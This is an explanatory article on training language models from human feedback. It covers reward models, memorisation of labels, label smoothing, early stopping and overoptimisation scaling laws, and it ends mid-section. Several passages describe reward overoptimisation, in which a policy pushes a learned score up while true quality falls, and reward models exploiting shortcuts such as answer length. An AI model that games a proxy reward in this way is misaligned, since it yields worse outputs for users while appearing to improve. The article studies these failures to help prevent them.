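# Fine-tuning a language model on human feedback without overfitting to individual pieces of feedback

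## How human feedback changes a model's weights

Fine-tuning on human feedback adjusts a language model, after its initial training on large amounts of text, using people's judgements of its answers. Companies that build chat assistants use it to make their models follow instructions, keep to a suitable tone and refuse dangerous requests. The judgement may be a choice between two answers, a score, a correction or an irritated reply. Each judgement is a *feedback instance*, meaning one person's reaction to one answer. The person who gives it is a *rater*, whether a company hired them to do so or they are a user of the product.

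A user who complains about an email wants the next one to be better. Training on that complaint changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to produce every answer for every user. The change can be too narrow, too broad or aimed at the wrong thing, depending on the steps that turn a judgement into new weights.

### Weights, gradient steps and imitation

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses billions of stored numbers, the *weights*, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. They call this distribution the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

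Training needs a *loss*, a number that is low when the model does well on an example. Calculus gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The full list of rates is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step on an email also changes the probabilities for a poem or a line of code, usually by a little. Without this effect, a model could not learn general habits from a few thousand examples.

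During pretraining, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in existing text. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) describe the result as an objective mismatch, because the weights capture the statistics of text while the user wants help. Lambert (2025) gives an example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then went on to text about executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped.

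The usual first remedy is *supervised fine-tuning*. Trainers collect prompts with good answers and continue training the model with the same loss, computed only on the answer tokens. They take smaller steps than before. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak learning rate fell from 0.0003 in pretraining to 0.00001 in supervised fine-tuning. Because the model learns only by imitating good answers, this method cannot show it what to avoid, or that one acceptable answer is better than another.

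Researchers with little computing power often freeze the original weights and train a *LoRA adapter*, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix as a correction. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used such adapters in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* to keep their experiments within budget.

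### The forms that feedback takes

In the most common form of feedback, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which produces a *preference pair*. As Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, and the chosen answer doesn't have to be correct, only better than the other.

Ratings, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up or down, are the main alternative to comparisons. People find it hard to use a scale consistently, which limits the extra information that ratings seem to offer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported this difficulty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and also found in synthetic tests that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. Some teams collect graded comparisons, from "slightly better" to "much better", and then reduce them to a win or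 loss before training, which gives slight and strong preferences the same label.

A rater can also edit the answer. The edited text can serve as a target for supervised fine-tuning, or as the preferred answer in a pair with the original. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) recommended asking raters to correct or describe faults when comparisons are ambiguous, because two people may disagree about which of two faults in a summary is worse but still agree that both are there.

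A written complaint can contain more information than any of these. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss," which specifies both the fault and the situation in which it is a fault. No loss function takes such a sentence directly, so a person or another model must first turn it into training examples.

Finally, a user's next message can contain feedback on the model's response. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort this feedback into praise, rephrasing of the request, pointing out an error with or without a correction, and asking for clarification. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. This feedback is noisy; for example, some of the praise went to models that had complied with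 requests they should have refused.

A user's next message can change a model's weights without any label or score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked for YES or NO only, got "YES, water is wet" and complained. The method runs the same model again with the complaint added to the prompt, and compares the probability of each token in the original answer with and without the complaint. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that the complaint made less likely, such as the superfluous words after "YES", and raises the probability of tokens that it made more likely.

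### From comparisons to a reward model

Most work on feedback builds on an older series of steps that was first used outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Such training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of behaviour, far too much for a person to score. So contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

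Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote story continuations in a requested style that raters preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied sentences from the article. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and according to OpenAI, labellers could work very quickly by choosing whichever summary copied. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept closer contact with their labellers and collected 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate examples.

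Their version has three steps: collect comparisons, fit a *reward model* to them, and train the policy to score well on the reward model. OpenAI used the same recipe for InstructGPT in 2022 and followed it closely for ChatGPT. According to Lambert, by 2026 the recipe had become one of several parts of a language model's later training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and leading developers go through many rounds of training.

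The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, researchers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that one item beats another with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as e to the power r, the formula becomes

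p = σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward model's scores work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions. The loss for one pair is −log p, where p is the probability the reward model gives to the rater's choice, so the loss is small when p is high.

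Suppose a user wants an email asking the boss for Friday off, and a rater prefers a draft without emojis to one with them. The pair's effect on training depends on the current gap between the two drafts' scores. The gradient of the loss is the difference between the gradients of the two scores, multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. This factor acts as the pair's weight in the update.

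| Score gap (plain minus emoji) | Probability p of the rater's choice | Loss | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

When the two drafts have equal scores, the pair has a weight of 0.5, and the training step raises the plain draft's score and lowers the other's. Once the plain draft's score is 4 points higher, the weight falls to about 0.018. Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly therefore have much less influence than pairs it ranks incorrectly.

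The loss never reaches zero, however. It is lower at a gap of 8 than at a gap of 4, and it would be lower still at 80. The push gets weaker but never stops or reverses, so for a single comparison the best score gap is infinite. This is the first cause of overfitting. More labels on the same pair would fix it. If ten raters judged the two drafts and seven chose the plain one, the loss would be lowest at a gap of 0.85, where p is 0.7. But repeated labels are expensive, and Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to more than one labeller.

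*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows the damage in a toy problem with three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first answer has a 0.27 probability of losing that single comparison. Whichever answer wins, the training loss is lowest when its score is infinitely higher than the other's, so if the third answer wins, training pushes the scores apart in the wrong direction. The problem disappears with unlimited data on a fixed set of comparisons. But human feedback covers a few common situations and many rare ones, so it looks more like the single comparison.

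A real reward model's scores cannot reach infinity, since they share weights and training stops at some point, but the tendency still shows. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of two preference datasets to compare its predictions on each pair with and without that pair in the training data. The more strongly users had preferred one answer, the more confident the reward model was on pairs from its own training data, but the strength of the preference made much less difference on unseen pairs. They conclude that training widens the score gap on easy pairs because that is a safe way to lower the loss. The training objective for one dataset used the strength of users' preferences, which would produce part of this effect, but the pattern also appeared in the other dataset, where the objective did not use it.

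Christiano and colleagues had already changed the formula in 2017. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when two clips differ greatly. Under that assumption p stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so one mistaken label can no longer produce a very large loss.

### From the reward model to the policy

In the third step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of the rest. The objective is to maximise

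average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The first term pulls the policy towards answers with high scores, and the second limits how far it moves from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is expressed in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero when the two distributions are the same. It grows fastest when the policy favours answers that the reference model would hardly ever give. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

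For a fixed reward model, this objective has an exact solution: an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). If the reference model writes each of the two drafts half the time and the plain draft scores 4 points higher, the policy chooses the plain draft 73% of the time with β = 4, at a divergence of 0.11 nats, and 98% of the time with β = 1, at 0.60 nats. If the loss with no floor had inflated the score gap to 40, the policy would choose the emoji draft less than once in 20,000 times, even with β = 4.

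Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the scores are meaningful. The second reason matters because no people are involved in this step. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million sampled answers but used at most 60,000 human judgements, so the reward model's errors had many chances to affect the result. Chaudhari and colleagues list wrong scores on unfamiliar inputs among the method's basic limitations, and attribute them to the combination of scarce feedback and a flexible network.

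The KL term also penalises wanted and unwanted changes alike, because it only adds up how much the probabilities shift over all the training prompts. If the shifts are equal, losing the emojis in an email to the boss adds as much to the penalty as losing them in a birthday message. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, starts from the same objective.

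### Three ways to learn the wrong thing

The user's request, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", has a *scope*, the set of prompts to which it should apply. Its scope is every prompt in which this user asks for an email to this boss, on any subject. Training can fail in three ways to produce the behavior the user asked for.

*Memorisation* is fitting a feedback instance in a way that does not help predict unseen ones. For example, a model trained on a plain email asking for Friday off may write that email plainly but still put a smiling face in an email about a late report. Verhoeven and colleagues measure memorisation of a preference pair as the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's choice when the pair was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. If these were 0.98 and 0.55, the difference of 0.43 would measure what the reward model learned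 about that pair alone.

*Overgeneralisation* is applying a correction to prompts for which it was not meant. For example, a model told not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss may also stop using them in party invitations and messages to the user's sister. Stephan and colleagues found that with existing methods, the better a model followed feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed on other prompts.

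*Overoptimisation* is training so hard against a learned reward that the learned score rises while true quality falls. Researchers call true quality the *gold reward*, and experiments usually use a larger scoring model in its place. Suppose the reward model has learned from a handful of pairs to score plainer emails higher. Training first removes the emojis, which improves the emails. Further training removes the exclamation marks, then the greeting and the thanks, and the score keeps rising even as the email to the boss shrinks to one curt line.

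Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, so testing it on held-out comparisons will reveal the problem. An overoptimised policy gets better at what the reward model measures, even on new prompts, but the reward model measures the wrong thing. Both failures can have the same cause. In Zhu and colleagues' three-answer problem, one mistaken label distorts the reward model, and the policy then settles on an answer whose true reward is zero.

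A model that learns nothing from the feedback avoids all three failures. Its policy stays identical to the reference model, so its KL divergence is zero, it memorises no instance and it leaves birthday messages unchanged, but the user still has to delete emojis by hand. Stephan and colleagues therefore count failure to follow the feedback as a fault alongside overgeneralisation, and a proper test of a method measures both. Most safeguards risk this failure because they weaken the update, whether through a larger β, fewer passes over the data or less trust in rare labels. Zhu and colleagues' remedy, for example, deliberately ignores comparisons that appear only rarely in the data. This is prudent in their toy problem, where the lone label is wrong 27% of the time. But that label is right the other 73% of the time, and a request from one user about one boss will always be a lone label.

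## Training a reward model without memorising its labels

A reward model usually has far more weights than training comparisons. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT had 6 billion weights and learned from raters' rankings on 33,000 prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A network of that size can match the raters' labels on nearly every training pair, including the mistaken ones, because each pair differs from the others in some detail of its wording.

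*FLoRA* (2025), a robotics paper, points out that many different reward functions can fit the same preferences. So two reward models can rank every training pair the same way but score the next email differently. The paper cites experiments in which irrelevant features and more complex models produced wrong reward functions even with thousands of comparisons.

Fitting the training pairs too closely also makes the scores on new answers too extreme. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on the gap between two answers' scores. The loss therefore depends on the size of the gap as well as on which answer scores higher. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of new pairs correctly. If every gap is 0.85, the model assigns each of its rankings a 70% probability of being correct, and its average loss is 0.61.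 If further training stretches every gap to 5, the model still ranks 70% of pairs correctly but assigns each ranking a probability of 99.3%. Its average loss rises to 1.51, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both answers in every pair the same score.

These two reward models would score the same on a test that only counts correct rankings, but policies trained on them would behave differently. If the reference model writes two drafts equally often and β = 1, then on the 30% of pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, the policy would write the worse draft 70% of the time with the smaller gap and 99.3% of the time with the larger one. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking a reward model's *calibration* (whether its predicted probabilities match how often it is right) and its effect on the policy, as well as its accuracy on held-out pairs.

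### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues call their measure *counterfactual memorisation*. It is the average probability p of the rater's choice when the pair is in training, minus the average p when the pair is held out. Because the measure uses probabilities, a pair can count as partly memorised even if the model ranks it correctly whether or not it trained on that pair.

The researchers put every pair in 20 of their 25 training subsets and held it out of the other five. They divided the data by user, so each model trained on either all of a user's choices or none of them. Otherwise, a model could have learned a user's taste from some choices and used it to predict the held-out ones, which would have made those pairs look less memorised than they were.

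One dataset, PRISM, has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users in 38 countries, who scored answers from 1 to 100. The answers in the first turn of a conversation came from a pool of 21 language models. The other dataset, Community Alignment, supplied about 137,000 pairs from 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States, who picked the best of four answers, all written by the same model.

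For most pairs, the reward models gave the rater's choice a high probability whether or not they had trained on the pair, and heavily memorised pairs were rare. To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, the researchers described every answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness, flattery and refusal, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They trained a small network to predict memorisation from the differences between the two answers. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

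The strength of the user's preference was one of the best predictors of memorisation in both datasets. Verhoeven and colleagues call this memorisation of easy pairs a misallocation. They would want a reward model to handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only close calls and controversial subjects.

The reward models also memorised traces of how researchers had collected each dataset. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward models weren't given the names, but they could detect differences in style, and they ranked the 21 language models in nearly the same order as the users did. This shortcut fails when a user prefers an answer from a generally unpopular model. The reward models did much worse on such pairs when they were held out, but only somewhat worse when they were in the training data, so the reward models had memorised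 the exceptions individually.

Community Alignment has no such clue, since one model wrote all the responses. On this dataset, the reward models memorised the choices of users with at most a secondary education. These users wrote about the same topics as everyone else, in English of similar quality, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

On unseen pairs, the reward models too strongly favoured longer and more complex answers, and answers that did what the user asked. When a user had chosen a short answer or a refusal, the models tended to get the pair right only after training on it. In PRISM, the most memorised group included chosen answers of a single word. Similarly, if someone prefers a curt email to a long, chatty one, a reward model can fit that choice by memorising the pair and still give the longer draft a higher score next time.

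These results are associations, because the researchers did not alter any feature to test whether it caused memorisation. The estimates are noisy, with only five held-out runs per pair. The reward models were small, with 1 billion weights, although a shorter repeat on PRISM with a 3-billion-weight model gave results that correlated strongly with the smaller model's and showed slightly more memorisation. The researchers also trained for three epochs (passes over the data) to study memorisation past the point where a developer would stop. Held-out accuracy was best after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% by the end of the third.

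The training also used two common safeguards, which were a penalty that keeps scores centred and LoRA adapters that left only 2% of the weights trainable. To limit overfitting, *FLoRA* similarly updates a few low-rank parameters and keeps the original reward model. Earlier studies reviewed by Verhoeven and colleagues mostly found that adapters memorise less than full fine-tuning at the same level of performance, but their own results show that adapters still memorise to some extent.

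### Limiting the influence of a single label

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so their loss uses 0.9p + 0.05 in place of p. A related remedy, *label smoothing*, changes the label instead. It trains the model towards a probability such as 0.95 that the rater's choice is better, rather than towards certainty. Labels between 0 and 1 are called *soft labels*.

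Both remedies build in a 5% chance that the label is wrong, but they change training differently. The table shows the weight each remedy gives a pair in the update. A negative weight means training narrows the gap.

| Score gap (rater's choice minus the other) | Standard loss | 10% random answers | Soft label of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.9997 | 0.006 | 0.950 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.240 | 0.932 |
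| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.017 | −0.032 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | −0.050 |

Assuming that raters sometimes answer at random protects against mistakes, because a label has almost no effect if the reward model is already confident that the rater chose the worse answer. But pairs that the model ranks correctly get almost the same weight as under the standard loss, so the gap between their scores can still grow without limit. A soft label of 0.95 stops this growth. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 2.94, where p equals 0.95, and training pushes the scores back together if the gap gets any larger. However, a mistaken label keeps nearly all of its influence when labels are softened this way.

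Neither remedy distinguishes a mistaken label from a real correction. Suppose a reward model has learned from thousands of cheerful messages that emojis deserve high scores. The first user to object to them will contradict a confident prediction, and under the random-answer assumption the model will learn very little from the objection.

Christiano and colleagues also used an ℓ2 penalty, which adds the sum of the network's squared weights to the loss and so discourages the large weights that extreme scores require. They adjusted the penalty's strength to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A ratio near 1 suggests that the penalty is too strong and the network is learning too little from its data, while a ratio well above 1.5 suggests that it is memorising.

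Finally, they trained an ensemble, usually of three networks, and averaged the scores. Each network learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so a mistaken label could be missing from one network's data and appear twice in another's. Averaging reduces the effect of anything only one network has memorised, and ensembles can also limit over-optimisation when a policy is trained to maximise the scores.

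With these controls in place, the researchers reused their labels heavily. For the Atari games, they trained the reward model for 200 epochs before the agent started learning, then kept looping over the latest 3,000 labels. Their networks were tiny by today's standards; the ones for simulated robots had two layers of 64 units.

### Grouping the comparisons from one prompt

Much larger reward models could overfit in even one pass over the data if it was badly arranged. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked each rater to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, because one ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine.

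OpenAI first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. When a rater ranks nine answers, the ranking produces 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. Shuffling scatters those pairs across the epoch, so the model updates its weights on the same answer up to eight times. The pairs are also strongly correlated, since they all come from one person's ranking of one set of answers. If that person dislikes bullet points, that dislike may decide many of the pairs.

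The solution was to put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch and average their losses, so that each prompt contributes to only one update. Lambert points out that averaging also stops prompts with many answers from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the change greatly improved accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons. It also saved computing time, because the model processes each answer only once instead of once for every pair that includes it. Each final batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

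If a user regenerates an email five times and complains each time about the emojis, the training set may end up with many pairs that express one opinion. Treating them as independent evidence would give that opinion several times the influence of a single complaint and would repeatedly expose the model to the same text.

### Training for a single epoch

Even with grouped comparisons, OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model for only one epoch. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra epochs quickly overfit the model and clearly raised the held-out loss.

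In a single pass over the data, the reward model trains on each pair only once, so the size of each update depends on how well it predicts a choice it has never seen. In a second epoch, the gap between a pair's scores partly reflects the earlier update on that pair, so the training loss can fall even if the model gets no better at scoring new answers.

In *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere reports a more drastic failure, in which its reward models memorised so much that a second epoch over the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance". Cohere therefore trained them in two stages on different data. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled, for one epoch. The second used about 350,000 high-quality comparisons, with a peak learning rate about 13 times lower.

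The second stage used soft labels, some based on the strength of the human preference and others on ensembles of models. Where the ensemble contradicted the human label, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage. The most trusted comparisons had a label of 0.999. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best score gap for that label is 6.9, so even the most reliable comparison has a finite target. Trusted ties had a label of 0.5, which trains the model to give both answers the same score. OpenAI had dropped ties from the InstructGPT data.

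The finished reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a public test, and 72.3% on another test, RMB. Those scores reflect the data, the labels and the schedule together, so they don't show how much the soft labels contributed.

### Why stopping early protects rarely seen answers

Zhu and colleagues give a mathematical reason for stopping early. They consider a fixed list of answers, each with its own adjustable score, and take one gradient step on all comparisons at once.

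Before the step, every answer has the same score, so p is 0.5 for every pair and every comparison has a weight of 0.5. Each comparison therefore raises the winner's score by a fixed amount and lowers the loser's by the same amount. If there are n comparisons and the learning rate is α, that amount is α/2n. Adding up all the comparisons gives

score after one step = (α/2n) × (wins − losses)

An answer that raters have compared only once can move up or down by only one unit. In the researchers' three-answer problem, raters compare the best answer, A, with B 1,000 times and with C once. A should beat B about 731 times. If the rater wrongly prefers C in that one comparison, A has 731 wins and 270 losses, for a net score of +461. B scores −462 and C scores +1. A still ranks first by a wide margin, whereas training to convergence would have put C infinitely far above A.

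The rule is biased towards answers that raters have compared often. An answer that wins 60 of 100 comparisons gets +20, while one that wins all 10 of its comparisons gets only +10, although its record is much better. Early stopping has the same bias, so a good reply to an unusual request gets little credit, just as a bad one does little harm.

The result also describes a simpler process than real training. An epoch consists of hundreds or thousands of steps, and in a neural network each step changes the scores of answers outside the batch as well as those in it. The result explains why stopping early might work, but it doesn't establish that one epoch is the right amount of training.

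### Updating the labels during training

One gradient step may also leave the scores of common answers far from their true values. Zhu and colleagues designed *Iterative Data Smoothing* to let training continue without pushing rare answers to extremes. Every label starts at 1, meaning certainty that the rater's choice is better. After each epoch, the method moves the label towards the reward model's own prediction:

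new label = (1 − s) × old label + s × p

The number s sets how quickly labels change. In the language model experiments, s was 0.7, so after one epoch a label was 30% the rater's judgement and 70% the model's prediction.

For a rare comparison, one epoch barely moves the scores, so p stays close to 0.5. The label goes from 1 to 0.65, then to about 0.55 and 0.51, so after three epochs it is almost a tie and the model has little left to memorise. For a common comparison, the scores move quickly and, with suitable step sizes, p comes close to the raters' actual frequencies before the labels have changed much.

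The method can also reverse a rater's choice. If the reward model gives that choice a probability of only 0.1 after the first epoch, the label drops to 0.37. Since this is below 0.5, training now favours the answer the rater rejected, even if the rater was right.

The researchers first tested Iterative Data Smoothing on simulated problems with 10 or 20 possible answers and only 60 comparisons, using a single random seed. The loss on the true preferences eventually began to rise with standard training, but kept falling until training converged with Iterative Data Smoothing. A policy trained on the resulting scores reached the best possible reward.

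They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. A reward model with 6 billion weights supplied both the labels and the gold reward. Standard training overfitted after one or two epochs, while the loss under Iterative Data Smoothing kept decreasing. They then trained policies on the best version of each reward model. The gold reward started to fall after a few thousand steps with the standard reward model, but kept rising with the smoothed one.

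The 6-billion-weight model generated its labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so their noise was exactly the kind the theory assumes, and real raters may err differently. One bad round of label updates could also damage later training, so the researchers found it helpful to return to the best saved version of the model after each epoch.

The scores and labels both stop changing only when every answer has the same score and every label is 0.5, so given unlimited time, the method would erase everything it had learned. It therefore depends on well-chosen step sizes and on stopping in time, much like the one-epoch rule it was meant to improve on. The researchers also tried a version that gives doubtful comparisons less weight and keeps their labels unchanged. In theory this version can settle on the true scores, but in preliminary experiments it did worse and still overfitted.

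### Evidence that longer training can be harmless

Reward models don't always collapse after the first epoch. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models based on the 7-billion-weight Llama on three datasets of about 18,000 to 100,000 comparisons each. They trained until held-out accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. In a separate analysis, they trained for five epochs and noted that accuracy hadn't dropped significantly.

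This is weaker evidence against the one-epoch rule than it seems, because accuracy can stay steady while the scores become more extreme. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiment on comparisons of summaries, the standard reward model's accuracy did not drop much and its loss was only slightly worse, yet the policies trained on the two kinds of reward model still differed significantly in gold reward.

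A rising held-out loss is also inconclusive. When OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT's starting models to imitate good answers, the held-out loss rose after the first epoch. OpenAI still trained for 16 epochs, because the extra training improved the scores the answers got from both a reward model and human raters. These models were trained to write answers rather than score them, but the case illustrates why a developer should also test what the finished policy does.

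Small datasets may need more epochs. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) trained reward models for 30 to 50 epochs on 2,835 examples. To guard against overfitting, it kept the version that did best on separate development data, measured by accuracy for the models that compared answers. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), which deals with agents that learn by acting in an environment, stops training once the loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row, rather than after a fixed number of epochs. It treats overfitting as less of a danger with preferences than with demonstrations, because preferences are harder to fit.

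One epoch therefore looks like a sensible default for a large reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons or more. With a few thousand comparisons, several epochs are defensible if the developer monitors held-out loss as well as accuracy.

But stopping early does not remove shortcuts. Singhal and colleagues recorded the gap between the two answers' scores for every training pair from the second epoch to the fifth. Most gaps stayed near zero, which means the models had learned little from most of the data. Where the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not that was correct.

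The researchers tried to stop reward models from relying on length by changing the training data. One method removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. Another, random pairing, added pairs in which an answer that raters had rejected is labelled better than an answer to a different prompt. Length is a poor guide to which answer in such a pair fits the prompt. The table shows each reward model's held-out accuracy and the correlation between its scores and answer length.

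| Training data | WebGPT (questions and answers) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed most of the correlation on two datasets but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points on all three. Random pairing weakened the correlation without lowering accuracy, but its benefit to the trained policies was less consistent. In simulated comparisons, policies trained with the random-pairing reward models beat those trained with the original reward models 58% of the time on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

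Testing a reward model on ordinary held-out pairs can miss shortcuts, because those pairs come from the same users and language models as the training pairs. A reward model that recognises a popular model's style will do well on both sets. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users, or all the answers from certain models. OpenAI did some of this with InstructGPT, splitting its data by user and accepting at most 200 prompts from each.

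Another check is to reword an answer without changing its meaning and see whether the ranking flips. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) formally defines this fault. If a plain email outscores the version with emojis, but loses after "Could I take Friday off?" is changed to "May I have Friday off?", the reward model has learned something about that draft's wording rather than about emojis. The paper cites earlier work in which such inconsistencies also lowered the quality of policies trained on the scores.

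## How far to optimise against a reward learned from limited feedback

Even at their best, Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models misranked about three in ten unseen pairs. Such errors do more damage in policy training than on a test set, because training raises the probability of the highest-scoring answers, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

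*Best-of-n sampling* shows the effect without changing any weights. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose the policy writes 100 drafts of the email to the boss. Their quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and each draft's score is its quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. On average, the winning draft scores about 3.5 points above a typical draft but is only about 1.8 points better. The rest of the difference is error, because choosing the highest score favours drafts whose errors raised their scores.

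Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

If all errors were like this, optimisation would be wasteful but safe, since a higher score would always mean higher expected quality. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the answers that raters compared. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers that were always better when longer. It keeps rewarding length past the point where extra length helps, and it has no training data there to correct this.

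### How true quality rises and then falls

Asking people to judge answers at every stage of optimisation would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model, whose score served as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-weight policy against each smaller reward model and recorded how the gold reward changed.

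The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the learned score kept rising. Two formulas fit the curves, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n sampling: gain in gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. (The weight of the KL penalty is usually also written β, but it is unrelated.) Both constants depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

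For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in true reward can be modelled as αd − βd², where d is the square root of that divergence. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is d − 0.25d², which is highest at d = 2.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers sampled, n | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
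| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 drafts is therefore no better than choosing from six. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1, so where it peaks is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 nats. The formula breaks down very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

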